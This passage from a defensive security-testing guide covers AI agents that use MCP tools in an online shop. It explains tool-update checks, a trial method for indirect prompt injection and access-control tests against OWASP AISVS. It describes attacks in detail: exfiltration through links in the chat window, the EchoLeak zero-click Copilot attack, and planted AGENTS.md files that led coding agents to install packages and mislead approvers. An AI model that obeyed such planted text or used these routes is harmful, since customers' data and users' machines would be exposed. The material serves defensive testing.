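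4. Compare the live definitions with the record when the host starts, after every change notice and once a day.
5. Block any tool whose digest differs until someone approves the new version.
6. Repeat the fault tests for that tool and its row in the access matrix.

The daily comparison should cover every server. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) followed a public registry for 89 days and found that rechecking mainly the servers that had changed before misses too many changes.

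To check step 5, the tester runs a test server and adds an optional web address to one of its approved tools. The host passes if it refuses the next call to that tool. The tester then repeats the test without sending a change notice, because an attacker wouldn't send one.

Reviewers also have to decide which changes need attention. Ameur and colleagues compared four rules on 604 releases of 39 servers.

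| Rule for asking again | Approvals needed | What passes without review |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 | New behaviour behind the same definition |
| Any change to the permitted inputs | 1,197 | As above, and new descriptions |
| Only changes that make old calls fail | 617 | As above, and 412 changes that widened the permitted inputs |
| Any change that may widen the permitted inputs | 645 | New behaviour, new descriptions and changes that only narrow the inputs |

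Developers usually mean the third rule when they call an update compatible, but it is a poor guide to security. In one release, a tool for running commands gained an optional argument that selects the shell. Every old call still worked, but a rule the owner had written for one shell's commands might not hold in another shell. At least 76 of the compatible changes added or widened an argument that affects what a tool acts on, where data goes or how a command runs.

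The researchers proposed the last rule, which stops all 412 widening changes with about a third of the approvals that the first rule requires. But it doesn't check descriptions, so it would miss the altered order-lookup description. The shop has few servers, so it should use the first rule. In the study, that rule required between three and four approvals per update, which one person can review together. A company with hundreds of servers might use the fourth rule for inputs and review descriptions separately.

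Comparing a tool's definitions over time cannot detect a change in behaviour if the definition stays the same. A partial solution is to save the results of some harmless calls, repeat the calls regularly and compare the new results with the saved ones. *ProbeID* (2026) describes such an experiment with 59 tools. Seven began to give different results although every server's recorded version stayed the same. The automatic check detected only three of the seven, and three of the four it missed had just one saved call. Saving several calls per tool would help, but an attacker's server could still behave normally whenever it recognised a test.

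### Checking packages and their updates

A server listed in a public registry can still change what it does. Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, packages or addresses. In 40.6%, the change was silent, meaning the identifiers stayed the same while the description or destination changed. Many of these changes were probably improvements to the wording. The 370 servers (4.2%) whose remote address moved to a different host are more worrying. The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so an owner can't use it to check how a tool was defined last month.

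For a server that the shop installs itself, the tester checks each new version before it reaches the live system:

1. Fix the exact version of the package and everything it depends on, and record a digest of each file. The installation should stop if a digest differs.
2. Compare the package with the published source code, because a reviewer may have read code that isn't in the package.
3. Look up the package and its dependencies in public vulnerability databases.
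4. Install it in an isolated machine with fake credentials. Record the programs it starts, the files it opens and the addresses it contacts, including during installation, and compare them with the previous version's record.
5. Compare the tool definitions and repeat the fault tests.

A clean scan can't replace these checks. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the scanner mcp-scan detected only 4 of 120 malicious servers that the researchers had built. Scanners have changed since then, but an attacker can still test a new package against the public ones before releasing it.

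The shop can't pin the version of a server that another company runs, but it can record the server's host name, refuse redirects to any other host, and ask the company to notify it of changes. Saved test calls matter most for these servers because the shop never sees their code.

Pinning versions also delays security patches, and a monthly review of updates would have been too slow for the LiteLLM gateway flaw. The owner should set a deadline for urgent updates, perhaps two days, and automate enough of the checks to meet it. If an update can't pass the checks in time, it is usually safer to switch off the affected tool until it does.

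## Testing the assembled product with hostile content

The assembled shop assistant can leak customer records even if every tool in it passes its own tests. One example is the attack where a hostile web page leads the support worker's assistant to email the records out. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* lists the unsafe chaining of legitimate tools as one way agents fail.

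To steal data like this, an outsider needs a way to put text in front of the model, a tool that reads private data, and a route for sending data out. The software developer Willison (2025) calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attack that triggers an action, such as a refund, doesn't need access to private data.

### Listing the dangerous paths

The tester starts by marking what each part of the product can contribute to an attack. This table covers a support worker's session after the shop has replaced free-form database queries with fixed, read-only ones.

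| Part | Brings in an outsider's text | Reads private data | Sends data out or acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a web page | Yes | No | Yes, because the requested address can contain data |
| Look up an order | Yes, in delivery notes | Yes | No |
| Search customer records | Yes, in names and comments | Yes | No |
| Run an approved query | Yes, in product reviews | Yes | No |
| Send email | No | No | Yes |
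| Issue a refund | No | No | Yes, it moves money |
| Chat window | No | No | Yes, if the browser loads images or links in the reply |

The chat window is easy to overlook because it isn't a tool. Developers also tend to trust their own database, although customers typed much of its content.

Four sources of outside text, three of private data and three exits for data make 36 possible paths for data theft. Another four paths lead from outside text to a refund. A rule at each exit covers every path that ends there, so the product doesn't need 40 separate defences.

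| Path | Fixed rule that should stop it |
|---|---|
| Web page, then customer search, then email | The host accepts only recipients who are on file for the open case or whose address the worker typed |
| Delivery note, then order lookup, then a web request | The host fetches only addresses that the worker typed |
| Product review, then approved query, then an image in the reply | The chat page loads no outside images and shows outside links as plain text |
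| Delivery note, then refund | The host accepts only an order that the worker opened, and the payment service caps the refund at the amount paid |

Ordinary code enforces all four. Fixed rules did better than instructions in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that manage computer networks. Agents with no defence chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attack runs. Safety instructions in the prompt cut that to 25.6%, and a fixed list of allowed actions cut it to 5%. But a strict list can also block changes that someone has approved, so the tester also has to measure how well the agent does ordinary work.

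### Running one trial

1. Run an ordinary task with no hostile text, such as having the assistant summarise a supplier's page, and confirm that it succeeds.
2. Reset the data. Plant an instruction in a place where an outsider could write, such as a page, an incoming email or a tool result. It should ask for something harmless, such as emailing a dummy customer's record to a mailbox that the tester controls.
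3. Give the assistant the same task in the same words.
4. Check in the log that the planted text reached the model.
5. Record separately the call the model attempted, the authorization decision and the actual effect.
6. Record whether the assistant finished its task and whether its reply mentioned the planted instruction.

Step 5 needs three records because each combination means something different.

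| Attempted call | Decision | Effect | What the tester concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | The model ignored the text, so the trial didn't test the rule |
| Hostile email | Refused | None | The model followed the text and the rule stopped it |
| Hostile email | Allowed | Message arrives | The attack worked |
| Hostile email | Allowed | None | The rule failed, and something else, perhaps a mail fault, prevented the harm |
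| Hostile email | Refused | Message arrives | The product logs refusals but doesn't enforce them, or there is a second route |
| None | None | Tester's server receives the data | The data left without a tool call, probably through the chat window |

*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) shows why step 4 is needed. It audited an existing benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 hostile texts had never reached the agent, yet the benchmark counted all 39 as attack trials.

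Scoring an attack only by which tool was called is also a mistake. If the worker's task includes emailing a customer, the tester can't tell whether a call to the email tool was part of the attack without reading the recipient and contents. Shaw scored the same 258 recorded attack runs both ways and got a success rate of 21.7% when counting any use of the attacker's target tool, but 1.2% when checking the call's arguments.

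Step 1 can also show that a model can't do the work. One small model in Shaw's study failed all ten trivial tool tasks, so Shaw reported its security as unmeasurable.

The tester should also test each rule without relying on the model to attempt a hostile call. In the test copy, a short script replaces the model and always requests that call. The rule must block it every time. This test takes little effort, and it works even if the real model is too resistant to ever attempt the call.

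With the real model back in place, the tester varies where the hostile text appears. Rashidi (2026) found in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that the text's position in the sequence of tool results affected success more than its tone or the number of turns allowed. Cleaning only the first tool result would have caught 67% of the successful attacks, so a product that filters only the first page it fetches would have missed a third.

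### How many trials are enough

A model may ignore a planted instruction nine times and follow it the tenth. If an attack succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of seeing *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

`upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
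| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer. If the owner wants to show a rate below 1% while allowing one success, the plan needs 473 trials. Switching from the first plan to the second after a bad result would make the limit look better than it is.

Reports should also name the method used to calculate the upper limit, because reasonable methods can give different results. For no successes in 43 attacks, Shaw gives an upper limit of 8.2%, while the formula above gives 6.7%. Shaw's limit is higher because it comes from a two-sided interval, which allows a smaller chance of the upper limit being too low.

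The formula assumes independent trials, so each one needs a fresh conversation and fresh data, and a reply saved in a cache doesn't count. Even then, the results of 299 runs of one planted text apply only to that text, in that position, with that task. Running ten texts 30 times each covers more texts, but the limit for any one of them is then about 10%.

### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker tries many texts, learns from the failures and then uses the one that works, so a limit estimated from fixed test texts is too optimistic.

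The best evidence comes from a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI with several AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Against the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, a tester who ran 299 independent trials would have about a 22% chance of seeing no successes.

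But people broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken, the attacks worked at least half the time against the Claude and GPT models. This is the relevant rate for an attacker who already has a working text. Successes also accumulated at a fairly steady rate throughout the contest, so attackers benefited from persisting.

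The contest gave attackers some advantages. They could read the whole conversation that preceded the planted text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they had only one turn and couldn't respond to what the agent did next.

A defence that stops old attack texts may also fail once attackers know how it works. Shaw cites earlier research in which attacks designed around eight defences broke all of them, with success rates above 50%. To test for this on a small budget, the owner can give a skilled tester the rules, the logs of each refusal and a fixed number of attempts, say 200. The tester then reruns the most successful text in fresh conversations, because its success rate during the search is partly luck. The report should give the number of attempts before the first success and the success rate in the fresh runs.

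These figures each apply to only one version of the product. The same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Against Kimi K2, the success rate was 30% with step-by-step reasoning and 35% without it. The next model could just as easily be worse, so the tests need to be rerun whenever the model, a setting or the system prompt changes. Attacks that worked before are a useful start, but new ones are needed too, since developers may have trained the new model on the old attacks.

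### What the benchmarks measure

AgentDojo (2024) scored ordinary tasks and planted attacks together, so a defence couldn't do well merely by stopping the agent from working. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes the work that followed. WASP (2025) put hostile text into realistic web browsing and separated partial progress towards the attacker's goal from full success. *INFUSE*, published in October 2026, is among the newest and combines attack success with two measures of ordinary work.

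| 2026 benchmark | Size | Attack success | Normal task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, March | 41 scenarios, 37 of them in the final results | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model | Not scored |
| *NetInjectBench*, July | 238 attack runs with safety instructions, on three models | 25.6% | 72.7%, measured during attacks |
| Shaw, September | 43 attacks and 52 ordinary tasks | 2.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence | 92.3% |
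| *INFUSE*, October | 40 tasks | 19.6% on average | 77.5% for GPT-4o-mini with no attack |

These rows can't be used to rank products because they count different things. In the contest, most scenarios required the attack to leave no sign in the agent's final reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also met the conditions for the reply, so its success rate is 8.5%. A stolen record is a loss for the shop whether or not the assistant mentions it afterwards.

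Completion rates for normal tasks depend heavily on how they are scored. In *INFUSE*, a language model judged that GPT-4o-mini had completed 77.5% of tasks, while automated tests of the outcome passed only 37.5%. Shaw's 92.3% is probably too high as well, because Shaw counts a task as complete if the agent called all the required tools, regardless of the arguments. Shaw rejects this shortcut for scoring attacks.

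Hostile text can also disrupt a product's ordinary work even when the model rarely follows it. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed hostile text in only 8.4% of the *INFUSE* attacks, but the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when the text was present. That drop would be enough for an attacker who wanted to disrupt the shop's support desk.

Small benchmarks can't show which defence is best. In Shaw's tests, one of 43 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence, and none succeeded when the host offered only the tools that the request seemed to need. A difference of one attack is too small to show that limiting the tools helped. The defence that used a second model as a judge failed 11.5% of ordinary tasks, against 7.7% with no defence, a gap of two tasks in 52. Shaw concludes that the judge blocked too much. The task totals alone don't support this, but the log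 of individual decisions does, since the judge refused 6% of legitimate calls.

Published benchmark results can help the owner choose a model and suggest places to plant hostile text. But no benchmark contains the shop's tools, data or rules, so the 40 paths still need their own trials.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's mail, files and chats. In 2025 Aim Labs, a security research team, showed that an outsider could steal data from it by sending one email. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The team describes the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025).

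The email was written to look like a guide to several common workplace subjects. When an employee later asked Copilot about one of them, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's private material. Text in the email led the model to put private data into a web address in its reply. The employee's browser requested that address automatically, as it would for any picture, which sent the data to the researchers' server.

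Microsoft had safeguards at several points. A classifier checked for hostile instructions, but this email addressed its human reader and never mentioned an AI. A filter removed outside links from replies, but it missed some ways of writing them. The page also limited which sites the browser could load images from, but the permitted list included a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request.

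Two boundaries failed. Text from outside the company could direct what the model did with private data, and the model's reply could trigger a request to an outside server. Copilot didn't need an email tool to leak data, because the data could leave through the chat window.

To expose the fault, a tester would send an email from an outside account, put a unique phrase in a private file, ask an ordinary question and watch for the phrase at a server the tester controls. Watching the server matters because the browser's own log would have shown only a request to an approved Microsoft address. The tester can also check whether the page can leak data without using the model, by placing test links and images in a reply, in every format the page can display, and seeing whether the server receives a request.

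According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May. Microsoft said no customers had been affected. Ravia calls the case the first practical attack of its kind and recommends guardrails that recognise such attacks as they happen, which Ravia's company sells. Willison considers it an extended variant of an attack already known from a dozen products. Willison seems closer to the truth about how the data got out, though this attack was much more serious because it required no click.

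*EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, proposes better filtering, separating material from different sources in the prompt, and isolating the model's output. Isolating the output is more worthwhile than improving the filter, because it doesn't depend on recognising the next attacker's wording.

### Instruction files in the Downloads folder

Coding agents read instruction files, such as `AGENTS.md`, that developers leave in a project folder. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described one that the company had found in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes but included an instruction for OpenAI's agent Codex to install a malicious software package. Forever Security's software blocked the installation before any code ran.

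The company explains the problem as a combination of two behaviours that are harmless separately. An agent follows the instruction file in the folder where it starts, and a website can save a file to Downloads without asking. Operating systems make people approve a downloaded program before it runs, but this doesn't apply to plain text.

It is not known how the customer's file got into the Downloads folder. Forever Security demonstrated that a website can put one there. David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the attack also needs someone to start an agent in that folder. Forever Security reports that about half its customers do this, but David could not check the figure.

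In the company's tests, Codex carried out the attack in more than 90% of attempts. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*, explains that most of these tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and that the researchers ran the real package once, on an isolated machine. Such tests should work this way, because opening the calculator proves that the agent ran an outsider's command. The planted file was long and dull. Codex refused a short request to install the package, so a tester who tried only short, blunt instructions would have reported that it was safe.

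The failure was at the boundary between files the user has chosen to trust and files anyone can supply. Codex asks the user whether to trust a folder, but its contents can change after the user answers. The agent could also change its own settings, so the attacker's command would run in later sessions in any folder.

In one test, the tester puts a harmless instruction file in every folder that a browser, mail program or file-sharing service can write to. The tester then starts the agent in each folder, gives it an unrelated task and records any new programs or packages and any changes to the agent's settings. A second session in a clean folder shows whether the effects persist.

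OpenAI and Anthropic do have things to patch, although Forever Security argues otherwise because the agents did what their developers intended. An agent could refuse to load instruction files from Downloads, or ask the user for approval again when a file is new, as a host should when a tool's definition changes. The operating system could also stop the agent from changing its own settings. Each is a fixed rule that a tester can check with a script.

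### Whether approval prompts help

The last defence is usually a person who can refuse a change, but that person may be misled about what the change does. In a test of Anthropic's Claude Code, Forever Security's researchers wrote an instruction file that asked the agent to save a new network address, described as the company's internal gateway. The address belonged to the researchers, and using it would have sent them the user's login token. A user who saw only "internal gateway" would have no reason to refuse. Markovic notes that Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change and often refuses suspicious ones, but it still followed the instruction in about half the tests.

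Microsoft's summary of the OWASP list includes the risk that attackers exploit people's trust in an agent to get unsafe actions approved. Waiting for the assistant's final reply doesn't help, because the action has already happened by then. In Shaw's tests, the one successful attack on GPT-5.6 Terra ended with a reply that mentioned only the ordinary task. Dziemian and colleagues note that the full record of tool calls is usually too long for people to inspect.

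Suppose the hostile page has led the shop's assistant to prepare an email containing customer records. The prompt determines what the worker can do.

| What the prompt shows | Can the worker see the problem? |
|---|---|
| "Allow the assistant to send an email?" | No |
| "Send the summary to the supplier", in the model's words | No, because the description may be false |
| The recipient's address and the full message, copied from the call | Yes, if the worker reads it and recognises that the address is wrong |
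| The same, with a note that the message contains customer records and that the worker asked only for a summary | Yes, and the worker doesn't have to work out what is unusual |

The tester first checks that the approval prompt shows the message accurately. In the test copy, a script supplies a harmless-looking description with a hostile recipient, and the prompt must show the real recipient. The tester also tries to change the recipient after the worker has approved the message. The host should send exactly what it displayed or ask for approval again. The tester checks long messages separately, since a prompt that cuts off after a few lines may hide the records below.

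The next test is a trial with support workers, who agree in advance to take part but don't know when the hostile requests will appear. Each worker handles a normal afternoon's approvals in the test copy, with one hostile request among them. The tester counts the hostile requests that workers approved and the legitimate ones they refused, then asks each worker what information they based the decision on. Even if 20 workers take part and all of them refuse the hostile request, the 95% upper confidence limit on the approval rate for hostile requests is about 14%.

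That limit is probably optimistic, because it comes from people who had agreed to a security exercise, and a worker facing a queue of customers will read less carefully. The rule on recipients should therefore stay even if every worker passes. Approval should be reserved for cases that a rule can't decide, such as whether a legitimate customer deserves a large refund.

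## Standards that supply testable requirements

The tests so far compare the shop assistant with the shop's own rules, but customers, auditors and regulators usually ask how a product measures up to an outside document. These documents serve different purposes, so an assessor has to know which kind a document is before drawing a conclusion from it.

| Kind of document | Example | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
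|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | OWASP's Top 10 lists | The team considered the common ways such products fail | Whether any control works |
| Testing guide | OWASP's AI Testing Guide | The tester used a published method | What this product should allow |
| Verification standard | OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS) | The tested version met specific requirements | Faults that no requirement covers, and later changes |
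| Development framework | NIST's Secure Software Development Framework | The team works in a way that should prevent and catch faults | Whether this product has a fault |
| Legal duty | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act | The seller has evidence to show an authority | Whether an attacker could still get in |

A buyer learns very little from a claim that a product "complies with the OWASP Top 10", because the Top 10 lists risks without defining what counts as passing.

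### OWASP's lists of risks

OWASP released a new Top 10 for applications built on language models in September 2026. Its compilers tested the experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). In the same announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says the ranking and the incident record match most clearly on excessive agency, which is a good reason to test permissions early. The announcement gives no incident counts, so an owner can't use it to estimate how likely the fault is.

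The *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025), published in December 2025, covers products that plan and act through tools. More than 100 researchers and practitioners contributed to this list of risks and mitigations. It matches several entries to real cases, including EchoLeak under ASI01 (agent goal hijack) and an incident with Amazon's coding assistant Q under ASI02 (tool misuse). Because the entries overlap, the number of entries a test report mentions doesn't measure how many faults the tester found. For example, the hostile web page that makes the support worker's assistant email customer records fits both ASI01 and ASI02.

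OWASP's MCP Top 10 was still in beta in late November 2026, the third of five planned phases. Most of its entries match tests in earlier sections, including exposed tokens (MCP01), permissions that grow over time (MCP02) and insufficient authentication and authorization (MCP07). Missing logs (MCP08) and servers set up without approval (MCP09) are easy to leave out of a test plan because neither is an attack.

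The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose sponsors include Google, IBM and Microsoft, published a longer list of threats to MCP in January 2026. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Extensive Taxonomy for Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) counts nearly forty threats in twelve categories and separates familiar security problems that AI makes worse from those that arise only when a model calls tools. This distinction helps an owner decide who should run each test, since an ordinary web tester can handle much of the testing for familiar problems. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol Security* (2026) has a section headed "Status: Draft", so a contract that cites the paper should give the date of the copy used.

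### Labels that change meaning

OWASP renumbers its language-model list with each edition, and the same label can refer to unrelated risks.

| Label | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM03 | Training data poisoning | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM06 | Sensitive information disclosure | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM08 | Excessive agency | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |

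If a supplier reports "no LLM03 findings" without giving a year, the shop can't tell whether the supplier tested permissions or looked at its software packages. Old numbers are also still in use. For example, a RAND table of security controls labels excessive agency LLM08.

The MCP labels have a different problem, because other people use them for their own categories. The Corvus audit of live servers sorts its findings under MCP01 to MCP10, but its categories are not OWASP's, so adding its counts to a report organised by OWASP's list would mix unrelated faults. Category names can differ even in a document that follows OWASP's list. Microsoft's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which maps the company's agent governance toolkit to the beta, calls MCP06 "Intent Flow Subversion", while OWASP's page calls it prompt injection via contextual payloads. A test report should give the publisher, edition and full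 name of each category as well as its number.

### Guides for testers and developers

A testing guide supplies procedures. OWASP classes its AI Testing Guide as an incubator project, meaning it is at an early stage. Cyber Compliance Watch says version 1 is for developers, security testers and auditors. Following the guide makes a tester's work easier for someone else to repeat, but it can't replace the shop's access matrix. If a tester reports following the guide and finding nothing, the report should list which of the guide's tests they ran.

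OWASP also published a guide to building MCP servers in February 2026. According to Cyber Compliance Watch's summary, developers should treat each server as a high-risk environment, isolate sessions in containers and never pass a client's token on to another service. The token rule is easy to test because it is a flat prohibition, and the dummy delivery company already provides that test.

### Version 1.0 of AISVS

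AISVS comes closest to what a tester needs. OWASP describes it as a catalogue of testable requirements for AI-enabled systems, modelled on its older standard for web applications. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, including chapters on access control, agents, MCP and monitoring. The standard deliberately leaves out governance, risk assessment methods and tool recommendations.

Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI application. Level 2 is for production systems, especially those that serve customers or process personal data. Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. The shop assistant answers customers and reads their records, so it should aim for Level 2. A companion wiki lists the threat behind each requirement, how to verify the requirement, and the limitations of the available tools. A tester planning many tests should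 probably start there.

Descriptions of AISVS go out of date quickly. Xygeni, a security vendor, dates the release to June 2026, but the programme for a talk on 25 June, listed by OWASP (2026), still described AISVS as having more than 400 requirements in 14 chapters. A supplier that claims to meet AISVS may have worked from a draft with a different structure.

Individual requirements also changed. In *C9 Autonomous Orchestration & Agentic Action Security*, a draft of the agent chapter, requirement 9.4.4 requires an agent's credentials to rotate on a schedule and when there are signs of compromise, with rapid revocation. In version 1.0, C9.4.3 mentions only "a defined schedule". OWASP recommends including the version when citing a requirement, as in `v1.0-C9.4.3`.

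The same requirement leaves the replacement interval to the owner, so even replacing credentials once every ten years counts as a defined schedule. To make the requirement useful, the shop has to choose an interval, say 30 days. The tester then checks the dates of the last few replacements and tries an old credential, which should fail.

### Three requirements turned into tests

A requirement becomes a test once someone writes down the action to perform, the result that counts as a pass and the records to keep. The examples below follow drafts from before version 1.0, so a tester should take each requirement's final wording, number and level from the published standard.

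**Access control.** The draft calls for the data access layer to enforce a user and tenant filter on every database query. That layer is the shared code or database rules through which all queries pass. The customer ID that the shop added to its order query stops the known fault, but a developer could still forget to include the ID in a new query.

To test the requirement itself, a developer adds a query for all orders, with no customer filter, to the test copy. The tester runs it as customer A and then as customer B. The product passes if each run returns that customer's orders and no one else's. If either run returns both customers' orders, protection depends on every developer remembering the filter. If neither run returns any orders, the test does not show that the query works.

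The tester uses the product's own database account, because an administrator's account may bypass the rules. In PostgreSQL, the account that owns a table normally bypasses row filters too, so a product that connects as the owner can fail even if the filter is correct. The evidence is the query that reached the database, the account that ran it, the filter's configuration and the rows returned, with the planted phrases that identify A's and B's records.

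**Agent permissions.** When an agent acts for a user, the draft agent chapter requires two separate checks, one on the agent's own permissions and one on what the user has delegated to it. The action needs both. For refunds, this produces four cases:

| Assistant may issue refunds | User may issue refunds | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, a support worker | A refund in the payment company's test mode |
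| Yes | No, customer A | Refusal |
| No | Yes, a support worker | Refusal |
| No | No, customer A | Refusal |

Testers often skip the case in which a support worker has permission to issue refunds but the assistant does not. A product that uses the worker's token will issue the refund anyway, because it has no permissions of its own to check. Testing with both permissions missing adds little, since either missing permission would explain a refusal.

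The product passes if only the first call moves money in the payment company's test account. The tester keeps the account's records and the log of each decision. The log should include the policy version that applied and the result of each of the two checks, because "denied" alone doesn't show which check worked.

According to Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, version 1.0 of the standard requires MCP servers to validate the access token, including its claims, on every request. The draft lists four things to check: who issued the token, which server it is for, when it expires and which scopes it carries. Testing this requirement therefore takes at least five calls.

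| Token sent to the order server | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Correct in every respect | A's order |
| Names a different issuer | 401 |
| Names a different server as its audience | 401 |
| Expired an hour ago | 401 |
| Has no scope for reading orders | 403 |

Each faulty token must have a single fault and a valid signature from the test copy's authorization server. Editing a token by hand invalidates its signature, so the server may reject it without checking the faulty claim. Some servers receive tokens they can't read and query the authorization server about each one. For these servers, the tester changes the authorization server's reply instead.

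The tester resends the correct token between the faulty ones, all over the same open connection. A server that checks only the first request on a connection will accept the faulty tokens that follow. The product passes if all the correct calls succeed and every faulty one gets the expected refusal. The evidence is the decoded claims, the raw responses and the reason the server logged for each refusal. Testers should leave usable tokens out of the report.

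Passing these tests doesn't mean the assistant meets AISVS, because they cover only 3 of its 191 requirements. An accurate summary also lists every other requirement that applies at the chosen level as passed, failed or untested.

### What still comes from ASVS

AISVS builds on the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), which covers ordinary web applications and programming interfaces. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)* dates the current major version of ASVS, 5.0.0, to May 2025. AISVS focuses on risks specific to AI, so a product could meet all of its requirements and still have a login page that allows unlimited password guesses.

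| Fault at the shop | ASVS 5.0 chapter |
|---|---|
| The login page allows unlimited password guesses | Authentication |
| A's login still works after A logs out | Session Management |
| The ordinary order page shows B's order to A | Authorization |
| The authorization server accepts a changed redirect address | OAuth and OIDC |
| A search for O'Brien breaks the database query | Encoding and Sanitization |
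| A tool opens a file outside its folder | File Handling |
| An error message contains a database password | Security Logging and Error Handling |

Some faults fall under both standards, such as an MCP server that ignores a token's expiry date. The tester should record such a fault once, with both identifiers, so that the owner doesn't count one repair as two.

An organisation that already tests its website against ASVS can reuse those results for the shop's login and sessions, provided the assistant uses the same code. The order server has its own code and address, so it needs its own ASVS tests.

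### Voluntary frameworks from NIST and ETSI

NIST, the US government's standards institute, publishes the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). Version 1.1 dates from February 2022, and NIST issued a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025. The framework covers how a team works, including how it sets security requirements, reviews code, tests the running program and responds to reported flaws. A supplement from July 2024 applies these practices to generative AI. An assessor who finds that the shop follows these practices can say that the team is likely to catch an ownership fault, but must make a call for order 1042 to find out whether the fault is there.

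NIST's Cyber AI Profile, a preliminary draft from December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It describes outcomes for a whole organisation and is too broad to test a single tool call. The control overlays NIST proposed in August 2025 are more specific. Each overlay adapts controls from NIST's existing catalogue to a particular kind of system, and the plan includes overlays for single agents and groups of agents. The catalogue already contains controls for access enforcement and least privilege, so an organisation that uses it can attach the matrix tests to those controls without waiting for the overlays.

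ETSI, a European standards body, announced EN 304 223 in January 2026. The standard sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems throughout their life cycle. It grew out of a British government code of practice, which includes a provision limiting an AI system's permissions on other systems to those it needs (least privilege). The shop's count of excess permissions can serve as a test of that provision.

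None of these documents binds the shop by itself, but a contract can make any of them binding. A buyer who wants that should specify in the contract which version applies and what evidence the supplier must provide.

### Binding duties in the European Union

| Law | Applies from | Duty most relevant to access |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 25 May 2018 | Organisations must secure personal data appropriately and regularly test their security measures |
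| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning within 24 hours |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main requirements | 11 December 2027 | Products must have suitable protection against unauthorized access and secure default settings |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 in the law as adopted | Systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or output by exploiting vulnerabilities |

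The last date is unreliable because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the high-risk duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Many guides still list August 2026, so owners should check the date in the current official text.

Which law applies depends on what the company does with the software. If the shop serves customers in the EU, the GDPR covers its customer records whether or not a model is involved. A customer-service assistant does not normally count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the same host could if the shop used it to sort job applications.

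The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that companies place on the EU market. The shop's own website is probably outside it, but a company that sells the order-lookup server for other shops to install would probably be a manufacturer under the Act, with reporting duties that have already begun. It needs to know who is on duty to send the 24-hour warning, and it can time the report in the same rehearsal it uses to time the revocation of a stolen key.

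These laws set broad duties and leave most of the technical detail open. The Cyber Resilience Act requires protection from unauthorized access "by appropriate control mechanisms", but it doesn't prescribe a specific test such as the 33 calls in the access matrix. The matrix results are evidence that the protection is appropriate. An assessor can report that the product refused every forbidden call and leave legal compliance to a lawyer or the responsible authority.

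### Whether checklists help

The best argument for a checklist is that it raises questions while the design is still easy to change. Blueinfy's *Building Secure AI Systems Starts Before the First Prompt* (2026) reports that, in the security firm's own projects, sending AISVS questionnaires to developers at the design stage led them to find gaps themselves and reduced later redesign. The firm gives no figures and has an interest in such reviews, but the shop's case supports the claim. Asking at the design stage how the order server would identify the customer making each call could have avoided the shared token. Replacing the token now means changing the host, the server and the database rules together.

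The objection is that people come to treat completing the list as the goal. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, published by the vendor Obot, describes a security team that checks its product against the 2025 list and finds no problems, though nobody has vetted the MCP server its coding agent uses every day. The example is slightly unfair, because the list includes supply chain risks, which give the team a reason to examine the server. But the list doesn't require them to do so, and a team in a hurry can satisfy "supply chain" by scanning its software packages.

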